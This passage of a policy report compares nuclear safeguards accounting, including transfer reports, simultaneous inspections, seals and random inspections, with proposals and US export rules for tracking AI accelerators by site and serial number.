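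The paper proposed simple remedies. Each state should give the IAEA a permanent email address for questions about matching transfers, so that someone still receives them after an official changes jobs. It should also use a single set of material codes and software that flags unmatched domestic shipments before the report goes to the IAEA. Some authorities would need wider legal powers to run such checks. The paper also suggested that the IAEA publish unmatched transfers by country in its annual report, in the hope that embarrassment would prompt states to resolve them faster.

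These recommendations reflect the judgement of ten practitioners invited to a workshop from the United States, Canada, Japan, Euratom and the IAEA. All of them knew the system well, but the workshop did not measure how much each remedy would help. The subject had also received little study, and the last extensive review before a US project began in 2013 dated from 1984.

### Borrowing and simultaneous inspections

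Transit matching cannot catch borrowing, because neither site reports the move. Suppose a state stores identical drums at ten sites, and one site that is 50 drums short borrows 50 from another for an announced inspection. Each site passes, because the inspectors count the same 50 drums twice.

Inspectors can address this by visiting several sites at once. The IAEA safeguards glossary describes simultaneous inspections for this purpose, particularly at facilities that hold the same type of material. How well they work depends on how many sites the inspectors cover and what the state knows in advance.

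Say that inspectors choose *k* of *n* sites at random and arrive at all of them at the same hour. If the short site can borrow from only one particular neighbour, the shortage shows when both are in the sample:

Chance of detection = *k*(*k* − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1)

If the state learns the inspectors' list early enough and can borrow from any site, it will choose one they are not visiting, so only inspecting every site is certain to work.

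| Sites inspected at once, out of 10 | Only one possible lender | Any site can lend, list known in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2% | 0% |
| 5 | 22% | 0% |
| 8 | 62% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

The example deliberately understates what inspectors would catch. Fuel assemblies are numbered, so a careful inspector would notice F103 at a second reactor, or find that the assemblies present did not match the site's list. Borrowing works best with loose powder, unmarked drums and other material that looks the same at every site.

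Inspecting ten sites in the same hour takes a lot of inspectors. Seals let them spread the visits over several days, provided that no one can open a sealed store without leaving evidence. The inspectors count the drums at the first site, seal the store and go on to the second. Any drums the first site borrowed for the inspection are now stuck there, so the site that lent them is short. It can borrow from a third site, but no site can lend drums once the inspectors have sealed every store.

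The IAEA verified at least 24,000 seals in 2025, which suggests that checking seals is a large part of its field work. Inspectors had to remove many older metal seals and send them to headquarters for verification, which delayed the result. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a replacement that inspectors can check on the spot. Another system detects intrusions with a laser curtain around a storage area, so each cask doesn't need its own seal. By the end of 2024, it was running at five facilities in four countries.

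Transfers between two declared sites need attention at both the sending and receiving ends. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA approved a new procedure for verifying transfers of irradiated material between two Canadian facilities. Ukraine resumed shipments of spent fuel from three power plants to a central store at the Chornobyl site after the war stopped them in 2022. The IAEA relies on unattended instruments there that send data remotely.

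Verifying transfers takes inspectors' time away from other work. In the group of states with the most favourable safeguards conclusions, inspectors spent about 4 percent fewer days in the field in 2019 than in 2018, partly because they spent less effort verifying transfers in some of those states.

### Random visits and sealed declarations

Seals are of little use on material that workers handle every day, such as the stock of a fuel fabrication plant, which can't be locked up between annual inventories. The IAEA developed short-notice random inspections for such plants, and its glossary describes them as a way to improve coverage of domestic transfers.

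The operator enters each receipt and shipment in a "mailbox", typically a protected computer, before learning whether an inspector will come. It then keeps the material available for an agreed period. On a randomly chosen day, an inspector arrives at short notice, opens the declarations and measures some of the items. Because the operator has already committed to its figures, it can't limit false entries to days without an inspection.

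We can roughly estimate the odds by assuming a working year of 250 days, five random inspections, and a rule that each consignment stays available for five days. We also assume that an inspector always recognises a false consignment that is still there.

If a plant wanted to hide the loss of a significant quantity of uranium at 4 percent enrichment, it would have to falsify 1,875 kg. It could do so in a single consignment, which would be open to inspection for five days of the year:

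1 − (1 − 5/250)^5 = 9.6 percent chance of detection

Or it could spread the amount over 20 consignments of about 94 kg each. If their five-day periods did not overlap, there would be 100 days on which an inspector could find one:

1 − (1 − 100/250)^5 = 92 percent chance of detection

Random inspection is therefore much better at catching a repeated practice than a single large fraud. However, a single discrepancy of 1,875 kg, about as much uranium as four fuel assemblies contain, is easier to see in the accounts. In practice, inspectors measure only a sample, so both percentages are upper limits under these assumptions.

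Inspections have run into some practical problems. In 2019, operators at some facilities in five states were late in telling the IAEA, through mailboxes or other agreed channels, about changes to their plans, so planned inspections took more effort. Around one tenth of states caused difficulties with inspectors' visas, and about one fifth restricted or seriously delayed the approval of individual inspectors. An inspector who has to wait for a visa cannot arrive at short notice, and the application may reveal the visit in advance.

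The IAEA describes better randomization and more advanced technology as key to effective and efficient safeguards. The amount of nuclear material under its safeguards rose by 31 percent between 2009 and 2019.

### Auditing a national database

A national ledger can contain errors even when no government is trying to deceive anyone. The United States keeps its nuclear material accounts in the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System, a database that serves both the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. American plants, including those outside IAEA safeguards, submit their transfer forms to it.

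In February 2009 the Energy Department's inspector general published an audit of government-owned material that the department had provided to companies, universities and other licensees. At 15 of the 40 facilities reviewed, the department could not accurately account for the quantities and locations of some of it. The department had also agreed to write off material, including about 20 kg of enriched uranium, without fully understanding where it had gone.

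The auditors did not show that anyone had stolen the material, and some of it could have gone to another licensee or a waste site without the right form reaching the database. But if the records are wrong at more than a third of the places checked, they are little help in telling a clerical error from a theft.

Such errors were easy to miss because licensees with less than 350 grams of plutonium or enriched uranium did not have to send the database an annual inventory. If a form was lost, no later inventory would correct the balance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lowered the threshold to one gram starting in 2009.

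The position was worse for material abroad. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed American nuclear exports. The United States had estimated in 1993 that 17,500 kg of its highly enriched uranium remained overseas, and agencies could verify the location of only 1,160 kg. The database had been designed to record transactions, so agencies needed the countries that had received the uranium to tell them where it was.

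### Radioactive sources with serial numbers

Hospitals, factories and oil companies use sealed radioactive sources, which are small capsules of material such as cobalt-60 or caesium-137. They can't produce a nuclear explosion, but a thief could use the stronger ones in a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The sources are also portable, valuable and often moved by road.

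The American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* cites an IAEA incident database to which countries reported 730 thefts or attempted thefts of nuclear and other radioactive material from 1993 to 2025. Almost 55 percent happened during authorized transport, and over the past decade the share was nearly 70 percent. In more than 59 percent of the transport cases, no one has recovered the material. Countries choose which incidents to report, so the true numbers may be higher.

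The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tracks the more dangerous radioactive sources individually in its National Source Tracking System. Reporting became mandatory in January 2009. The system covers tens of thousands of sources held by roughly 1,400 licensees, and each entry normally gives the maker, model and serial number.

A licensee that makes, ships, receives, dismantles or disposes of a tracked source must report it by the close of the next business day. The shipper names the recipient and estimates the arrival date, so it is clear when a receipt is due. In the monthly nuclear reports, a missing receipt may not be due yet. If a tracked source should have arrived on Tuesday and the receiver has reported nothing by the end of Wednesday, someone can call to find out why.

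Every January, each licensee must also compare the sources it holds with its entries in the system, resolve any differences and confirm the result by the end of the month. If it discovers an error or a missed report at other times, it has five business days to correct it. A transfer that a licensee forgot to report should therefore be discovered within about a year, provided that someone checks the serial numbers on the sources.

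The tracking rules apply only to radioactive sources in the two most dangerous of five international categories. In an investigation published in 2016, the Government Accountability Office tested the controls below that limit by setting up three fictitious companies and applying for licences to buy a source in the third category. Regulators rejected two of the applications but granted the other. Investigators used that licence to secure an order from one seller, then altered the licence and secured a second order from another.

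They stopped before taking delivery. Together, the two sources would have reached the second category, where tracking is required, but each was below the limit on its own, so neither sale would have appeared in the tracking system. The office recommended adding third-category sources to the system.

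## Which reasons for nuclear reporting hold for AI chips

An AI accelerator is more like a tracked radioactive source than a drum of uranium powder. It has a serial number, nobody needs to weigh it, and it stays the same object until someone scraps it. This makes its moves easy to report, but not necessarily worth reporting. Governments report domestic shipments of nuclear material so that each site's accounts balance, investigators can trace a loss to a site or a journey, inspectors can tell when one site borrows material from another to hide a shortage, and they know which sites to visit.

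### Closing the balance at each site

A nuclear plant's material accounts are accurate only if the operator records every shipment and receipt. A data center could keep the same kind of accounts by counting accelerators. The count would have no measurement error, so a site that was 300 accelerators short would have either lost them or made a mistake in its records.

A government could avoid site balances by reporting only a national total, which domestic moves don't change, but a false total is harder to catch than a false site account. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* illustrates this with missiles. If Russia reports how many missiles it has at each base, inspecting a single base could prove the report false, whereas inspectors would need to know about many of its bases to disprove a total. Site accounts need transfer reports, because otherwise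 every shipment out of a site would look like a loss.

How accurate the chip accounts must be depends on the rule inspectors are checking. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider rules on AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. They suggest checking the location and owner of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, and perhaps exempting small users. They think declaring every chip would help but is not strictly necessary. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would need much more accurate accounts, because under its limit of 16 H100-equivalents, three missing servers could amount to a violation.

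### Two data centers that share 5,000 accelerators

Suppose a state declares 10,000 accelerators at each of two data centers, East and West, but has sent 5,000 of West's to a secret site, leaving only 15,000 at the two data centers. Inspectors count 10,000 at East on Monday. On Tuesday night, trucks take 5,000 of these to West, where the inspectors count 10,000 on Wednesday.

If the inspectors have only site totals, both sites pass, and the inspectors can't tell from their notes that they counted 5,000 accelerators twice. They would have found the shortage only by counting both sites at the same time.

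Transfer reports that give quantities don't help much against a state that moves accelerators between inspections to hide a shortage, because the state has no reason to report the move. For example, the books might show 10,000 accelerators each at East and West when 5,000 are missing from West. After inspectors count East, the state trucks 5,000 accelerators from there to West, where the count is on Wednesday. If it reported the transfer, the books would show 5,000 at East and 15,000 at West, and Wednesday's count would be 5,000 short. If it doesn't report the transfer, the books still show 10,000 at each site and both counts match.

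Serial numbers change the result. West's list has to contain 10,000 numbers, and half of them belong to accelerators that are now at the secret site. The borrowed accelerators have numbers from East's list. Baker's 2023 study describes a check proposed by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, in which inspectors pick numbers at random from a site's list and the operator has to produce those chips. At West, each number has a 50 percent chance of belonging to a missing accelerator, so ten picks are almost certain to find one:

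1 − 0.5^10 = 99.9 percent

The state could divide the missing numbers evenly between the two lists, so that only a quarter of each site's accelerators were missing. Inspectors who picked ten numbers at each site would still discover the shortage 99.7 percent of the time. But they must choose the numbers on the spot, because with a few days' notice the operator could bring those accelerators back from the secret site.

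Inspectors without site lists could write down the serial numbers they see and look for repeats, but they would have to read many more than they would with lists. Reading 100 at each site would give them about a 40 percent chance of seeing the same accelerator twice, and reading 300 would raise that chance to 99 percent.

The operator of West can still claim that it sent the missing accelerators to East last week and received others in exchange. If nobody has to report domestic moves, the inspectors must go back to East before they can reject that claim. A rule that every move be on file by serial number before they arrive would let them reject it at once.

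| What inspectors have | What they find at West | Can the operator explain it away? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site totals | 10,000 accelerators, as declared | Nothing to explain |
| Site totals and transfer reports by quantity | 10,000 accelerators and no reported move | Nothing to explain |
| Serial numbers for each site | About half of the requested accelerators are missing | Yes, by claiming a recent move |
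| Serial numbers and transfer reports by serial number | About half are missing, with no reported move | No |

Inspectors can detect the shortage from serial numbers, and transfer reports keep the operator from explaining it as an unreported shipment. The operator could still report a false shipment just before the inspectors came, so Baker's 2023 study suggests making sites keep chips for a minimum period between receiving them and shipping them out, an idea taken from the IAEA's mailbox declarations. All of this assumes that the serial numbers are hard to copy, since the operator could print 5,000 new ones if they were only on stickers.

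### Tracing a loss to a site or a journey

If a truck leaves one data center with 512 accelerators and 504 arrive at another, comparing the two sites' lists shows which eight are missing, and probably that they came from one server. With uranium, someone has to work out whether the two sites' scales disagree, but chips can simply be counted. Detecting losses in transit is therefore at least as good a reason to report transfers of chips as transfers of uranium.

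Tracing a loss also helps establish who is responsible, which is harder with chips because so many private parties handle them. A company, an employee, a reseller or a government could have taken the missing server. Baker and colleagues propose treating a failure to report a violation as possible evidence of involvement, because a cloud company or its government should notice a violation on its own premises or territory before an international body does. Matching shipment and receipt reports are weaker evidence if one company owns both data centers, since the same employee could write both.

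Chips may allow more time for reporting than plutonium does, because a large training run occupies thousands of accelerators for months. A thief can use an accelerator the day it arrives, whereas nuclear material needs processing first, but a report filed 30 days after the end of the month could still arrive before the run finished. The report would be too late if the stolen accelerators were the last few that a hidden data center needed.

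### Knowing where to go

Inspectors need to know which sites have accelerators and roughly how many. Data centers don't move, so an annual list would give inspectors most of the addresses. Transfer reports would show changes between lists, such as a new building filling up or an old one emptying shortly before a visit.

The number of sites looked manageable in 2023. Baker estimated that the world had 100 to 1,000 large data centers, and presumed that far fewer had cutting-edge AI chips. From a comparison with the IAEA's workload, Baker concluded that inspecting chips would cost less than nuclear inspections or a similar amount, counting anything less than ten times as much as similar. The estimate was rough and predates much of the AI building boom.

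### What makes chips easier or harder to track than uranium

Few companies make AI chips, so a register could record them from the factory onward. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the AI chip supply chain with that of the nuclear equipment that exporting countries control. Each of those nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Ansari warns that chipmaking is becoming less concentrated, which could weaken this advantage, and that the most ambitious hardware checks would take years to develop and spread.

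Chips are harder to track once they leave the factory. Uranium enrichment scatters tiny particles that inspectors can collect by wiping a surface with a cloth, but accelerators leave no such trace. Running accelerators use a lot of power and give off heat, which can lead investigators to a hidden data center, but accelerators stored in a warehouse use no power and give off no heat.

The trade is also very large. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped half a million H100s in 2023 and would ship 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. Many of the companies that buy, lease and resell accelerators have never dealt with licences or inspectors, which are routine for nuclear operators.

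Accelerators go out of date within years, whereas plutonium from the 1970s can still go into a bomb. An old mistake in a chip register therefore matters less over time. In a 2023 study, Baker suggests storing retired chips until they are obsolete, as an alternative to watching their destruction. But the same technical progress makes cheating easier. Baker and colleagues point out that factories produce more and faster chips each year, and that better algorithms get more out of them. The number of missing accelerators that should cause alarm would need regular revision.

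### Chips that people use from far away

Nuclear fuel can be used only where it is, but a customer can use a rented accelerator on another continent. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, gives the example of a processor in a Singapore server that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Its location would be the same in both cases.

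A system that records only moves would miss changes in who uses the chips, which is a serious problem for domestic transfer reports in particular. A company would have to report moving a rack between two of its own data centers, even if the users stayed the same, but it would not have to report renting the rack to a new customer without moving it.

Knowing where accelerators are is still enough to enforce some rules. Baker and colleagues observe that a limit on how much computing power someone may own doesn't require any check on how it is used. The verifier only has to confirm that nobody has a large undeclared stock. To enforce rules on training, inspectors need more information, but they still need to know where each accelerator is so that they can examine it or attach a monitoring device.

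Usage would have to go into a separate record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a register in which data center operators list their projects, the size of each, and whether it involves training a model or using a finished one. It rates the assurance from this basic version as weak, since an operator could probably falsify the register and could split one large training run into several that look small. Stronger versions would contain more detail about customers' work, which makes the next objection harder to answer.

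### Commercial and military secrets

A company's transfer reports would show when and where it was expanding, and with which hardware. Competitors would want that information, as would a foreign military choosing targets. Hoefer warns that tracking chips could do more to broadcast sensitive locations than to protect them.

Supporters reply that governments have already accepted riskier disclosures. Nearly all countries have reported the locations of their civil nuclear facilities to the IAEA, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker and colleagues also distinguish between owning chips and using them. Usage records could contain a company's valuable models and algorithms, whereas an inventory is much less useful to a competitor. Baker and colleagues suggest deterrence and physical shielding against the risk of attack, and note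 that technology for keeping usage records confidential could protect ownership records too.

Nuclear safeguards have a good but imperfect record on confidentiality. In 1998 the IAEA wrote that it knew of no substantiated case since 1970 in which safeguards information had been improperly disclosed, but two restricted annual reports later leaked. A chip register with serial numbers and dates for every move would contain much more information than a table of national totals, so a leak would do more damage.

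Negotiations over nuclear safeguards also involved a commercial dispute, because countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage. According to Baker's 2023 study, the nuclear-weapon states helped a great deal by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection. If the United States wanted other countries to report when they move accelerators, it might have to do the same.

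### Chips that nobody declared

A cheating state could use undeclared chips, which transfer reports would not cover. This is a serious objection, because Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under comprehensive safeguards agreements, and those safeguards alone were not enough for the IAEA to notice. Some of Iraq's secret work took place in buildings next to declared ones. By contrast, Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under such an agreement, although Iraq and Yugoslavia had planned to.

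Accounting may have worked so well that cheats had to use other routes, or it may have covered a route that few of them wanted to take. The record fits both explanations. Either way, a country that copied only the transfer reports would be copying the part of the system that the known cheats got around.

One argument for reporting is that chips are harder to obtain in secret than uranium. Baker argues that an accelerator at an undeclared site must have been either made in secret or moved from a declared site. Inspectors could cover the first possibility by watching the few advanced factories, and transfer reports from every declared site would cover the second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that chipmakers report their production and sales to an international registry. Transfer reports would then continue a record that began at the factory.

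That reasoning works for new chips but not for the millions already sold, most of them at sites that outsiders haven't identified. Baker and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and say only that "perhaps many" of these chips could have their locations and owners verified retroactively. The reasoning also fails if a country can make advanced chips in a factory that inspectors don't know about.

Developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many small data centers, which are hard to find by satellite. If the accelerators came from declared stock, a chain of records would still show them as missing, however widely they were scattered.

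Reports can also help when a state lies, because the state then has to keep its story consistent. Syria told the IAEA that large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, were for shielding hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed acid filtration as the intended use. The IAEA included this inconsistency, among others, in a report that concluded that Syria had very likely been building a secret reactor. The report came several years after Israel had bombed the site.

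### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Many critics reject the whole comparison between AI and nuclear technology. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, argue that the two technologies are too different for the same kind of governance. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, accepts that safeguards give confidence about nuclear material but doubts that the model suits AI, partly because AI is digital and hard to detect. One of Klyman and Piliero's criticisms in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) is that AI is a general-purpose technology in which private companies play a leading part. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) warns that the nuclear framework raises expectations too high and distracts from sector-specific rules.

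In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz agrees that the differences are large but argues that the comparison is still useful. It gives researchers concepts for describing rivalry between states, shows them what has failed before, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, none of which requires AI to closely resemble nuclear technology.

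Neither side's general argument settles whether to report moves of accelerators. The critics' point about software has less force here, because accelerators are physical objects that have to be shipped. But Hatz's defence doesn't cover this case, because copying a reporting system is a direct transfer of policy, which Hatz says requires close similarity.

Accounting for AI chips can closely resemble accounting for nuclear material, but it achieves less. Someone who diverts plutonium has the hardest part of a bomb, whereas someone who has trained a dangerous model can copy it and send it anywhere, after which the location of the original accelerators matters much less. Hatz's review identifies the release of trained models as a risk with no direct nuclear parallel.

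Supporters also qualify their case. Belfield's argument for controlling chips depends on the most advanced AI continuing to need enormous concentrations of hardware, and would be much weaker if developers learned to train such models across scattered sites. Baker described the conclusion of a 2023 study as "qualified optimism". Baker expected the problems to be manageable only after substantial preparation, and thought governments would tolerate less expense and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons because they gave AI security a lower priority.

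Other registers may be better models for parts of the problem. *Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows*, a forum post about possible precedents, lists firearms, cars and real estate alongside nuclear material, and readers suggested aircraft and controlled medicines. A car owner registers a sale but doesn't report taking the car to another city for a month, whereas nuclear operators report a change of place even if the owner stays the same.

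### What the reports would be for

A treaty that limits AI training provides the best reason to report domestic moves. As in nuclear safeguards, the state itself is under suspicion, and it could use its own companies' data centers to hide a shortage of accelerators. Inspectors would need to know where each declared accelerator was supposed to be, including after a move within one company. The draft by Scher and colleagues goes further than nuclear practice by requiring 14 days' notice and international approval before any transfer, even a domestic one.

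The export-control case for reporting covers fewer kinds of transfer. The US government wants to know whether a chip has reached a forbidden country or user, and a report of a move between two of a company's sites in Texas would reveal little about that. A report of a sale to a new owner would reveal more, especially in a country that smugglers use as a stopover. Ansari points out that export controls assume someone can check who uses a chip after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no way of doing either. Reports of changes of owner or user would help fill that gap.

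Domestic reports would help only if someone checked them. Hoefer objects that honest companies would bear the cost of tracking while smugglers carried on using front companies, and prefers stricter vetting of customers, closer supervision of resellers and better monitoring of cloud services. A front company could file a false receipt, but it would then have to show an inspector the listed accelerators, which is difficult if they are already in another country. The reports would go to the government of the country where the chips were, so the United States would see them only if that government agreed to share them.

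A government may want to know only how much AI computing power it has and where, perhaps to plan electricity supply or protect important sites. For these purposes, it doesn't need to detect data centers borrowing accelerators to pass an inspection. A total for each large data center once or twice a year would probably be enough, and reporting every shipment would add little.

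## Laws and treaty drafts on reporting where AI chips are

American export law already controls some transfers of accelerators within a single country, but it defines a transfer differently than nuclear safeguards do. A nuclear operator reports when material moves between sites, even if the same company owns both. Under US export law, an in-country transfer is a change in the end use or end user of a controlled item within the same foreign country. A company in Malaysia therefore makes a transfer when it hands a rack over to another company, even if the rack stays in place, but not when it moves the rack between its own data centers there and keeps using it as before.

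Most of the American rules follow users in this way, while treaty drafts pay more attention to places.

### The November 2026 rule

The newest American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they are going to a data center that will supply a "significant" volume of computing power to a company based in China, in another country under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. The same applies if the data center will supply a foreign subsidiary of such a company. The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media.

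Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an accelerator could legally rent one abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). According to the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. BIS wanted to close the gap behind Hoefer's objection to chip tracking, that a processor in Singapore may be running work for anyone.

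The duty to get a licence can arise long after delivery. If a data center starts selling a significant volume of computing power to a Chinese company a year after its chips arrive, whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, needs a licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even if the holder of the chips took no part in the original sale. A covered American chip also remains controlled after it is built into a foreign-made server. Data centers that sold such services before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face "future export restrictions".

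BIS deals with companies directly, not through a national authority. A Malaysian data center that needs an American licence applies to BIS, and the Malaysian government has no part in the procedure. However, BIS warns in the rule that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export controls.

Another difference is that a licence application describes a transaction a company wants to make, whereas a nuclear inventory change report records one that has taken place.

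### How many chips are 12 million units

The rule treats an amount of computing power as significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. If a chip has different speeds for different lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, not counting a shortcut that doubles the figure for certain data.

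TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

So 758 H100s are just enough to cross the threshold. They would fill 95 servers, or about eight 12-meter containers by Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate. The same calculation for other chips, using their makers' published speeds, gives lower numbers.

| Chip | Speed on 8-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
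| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 in a 72-chip rack | 5,000 | 40,000 | 301 |

The first two rows fit another American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which changed how the agency reviews applications to export certain chips in January 2026. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, chips must have a TPP below 21,000 to qualify for case-by-case review for export to China, and the H200 and the MI325X qualify.

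With B200s, a little over four racks are enough to cross the 12 million TPP threshold. As chips get faster, fewer of them are needed to reach a threshold set in TPP, and BIS doesn't have to keep a list of models up to date. A threshold set by number of chips would become looser each year, because the same number of chips would provide more computing power.

The threshold applies to the computing power that a data center supplies to these companies, not to its total capacity. A site with 10,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without a licence. An inspector who counted every accelerator in the building would still need the customer records to know whether the operator had crossed the threshold.

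### Linked data centers

A customer could get around a per-site limit by renting a little computing power at each of several sites. The rule therefore adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator in Malaysia rents a Chinese company 500 H100s at one site and 400 at another, and the sites are linked, the rule counts the computing power of all 900.

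| | H100s rented out | TPP | Above 12,000,000? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| East | 500 | 7,916,000 | No |
| West | 400 | 6,332,800 | No |
| East and West, if linked | 900 | 14,248,800 | Yes |

If the sites are linked, trucking 300 of the H100s from West to East makes no difference, because the total stays at 900. If they aren't linked, East would now be renting out 800, with a TPP of 12,665,600, and the operator would probably need a licence. Morrison Foerster lists a change from a permitted use to access above the threshold as one of the events the rule covers. A physical move can therefore matter under the rule only by changing what a site supplies to a customer.

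A group of linked data centers is somewhat like a material balance area, because moving chips within it doesn't count as a transfer. But the group's boundary depends on how the operator has connected the computers, so the operator might be able to split one group into two by changing the network, without moving any hardware.

Under the rule, a Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centers, 7,000 in all, without any site exceeding the threshold. If it trained one model across all ten, the sites might count as linked, but to tell, each operator would need to know what its customer was doing at the other nine. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be key subjects of public comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

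### Reports on American companies in five countries

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or transferred within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States, and subsidiaries with an American parent, don't need the licence "provided certain reporting requirements are met". The exporter, reexporter or transferor makes the report.

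This part of the rule comes closest to an inventory change report, because BIS asks for information about a transaction it doesn't have to approve. If a supplier ships 95 servers to an American cloud company's data center in Singapore, the supplier reports the shipment, and BIS can add it to what it knows about accelerators there.

But BIS's information could soon be out of date. If the cloud company later moved 40 of the servers to a second data center in Singapore and kept using them for the same purpose, the move would not be an in-country transfer, so the definition alone would not require a new report. Selling the 40 servers to a local company would need a licence. A register based on such transactions would show the first recipient of each consignment and any lawful change of user, but it could list the wrong building for years.

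The reporting duty also falls on the exporter. Its report can show that 95 servers left for Singapore, but to confirm that all 95 arrived, BIS would need information from the cloud company or a visit to the site.

### A count by site, twice a year

The most complete accounting of chips in American regulations came from the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system, with a special "validated end user" status for data center operators that passed vetting. CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* reproduces the conditions as they stood in August 2026. The November rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

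Under these guidelines, a validated company would send BIS a "complete facility-specific chip accounting" every 1 February and 1 August. It would list the quantities and types of chips it had bought, transferred and installed, and account for any reduction through loss, damage, failure, relocation or resale. These are nearly all the figures needed for a material balance.

Take a company that moves 512 accelerators from one data center to another and loses eight on the way. If it listed the relocation by site, the accounts would look like this:

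| | First data center | Second data center | Company total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Installed on 1 February | 10,000 | 4,000 | 14,000 |
| Relocation | −512 | +512 | 0 |
| Expected on 1 August | 9,488 | 4,512 | 14,000 |
| Counted on 1 August | 9,488 | 4,504 | 13,992 |
| Missing | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The accounts would reveal the loss and link it to the move or the second site. They would not identify the eight accelerators, since the guidelines call for quantities and types but do not mention serial numbers. If the truck left on 2 February, BIS might not see the figures until 1 August, four months after the deadline for a nuclear report of the same move. A separate condition required companies to take inventory when chips arrived and to report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days, but it mainly concerned deliveries from a chip supplier.

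If a company has to report all its sites as of the same date, it can't hide a shortage by moving accelerators between them unless it counts some twice and states a false total. Inspectors who visit the sites one by one could miss such a move, and the IAEA uses simultaneous inspections to try to prevent this. Same-date reporting costs almost nothing, although someone still has to check that the figures are true.

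Under the guidelines, companies with worldwide status had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving any chips from one country to another under that status. Domestic moves required no such notice, which may be because they didn't change the share of a company's computing power in each country, which the guidelines limited. A company based in one of a list of closely allied countries could have at most 25 percent of its AI computing power outside that group, and at most 7 percent in any one country outside it. An American company could have at most half of its computing power abroad.

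### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require checks on chips after they have gone abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, as it announced in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). In mid-November, senators were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Congress almost always passes the defense bill, and observers expected its final text in December. The Act had not become law by early December.

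Under the committee's text, the Commerce Department would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip. Newsroom America lists three options: facility inspections, company attestations, and signals that show a chip's location.

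The choice among inspections, company attestations and location signals would determine the level of detail. An inspector taking inventory can record each serial number at a site. A company might attest only that all its chips are where they should be. An individual chip can send a location signal as often as the system allows. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", while Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them.

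The Act would also give Commerce a year to write a rule requiring a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted, including when there is evidence of tampering. Commerce would set the deadline for reporting, allowing a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. An August 2025 version, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), placed the reporting duty on holders of export licences.

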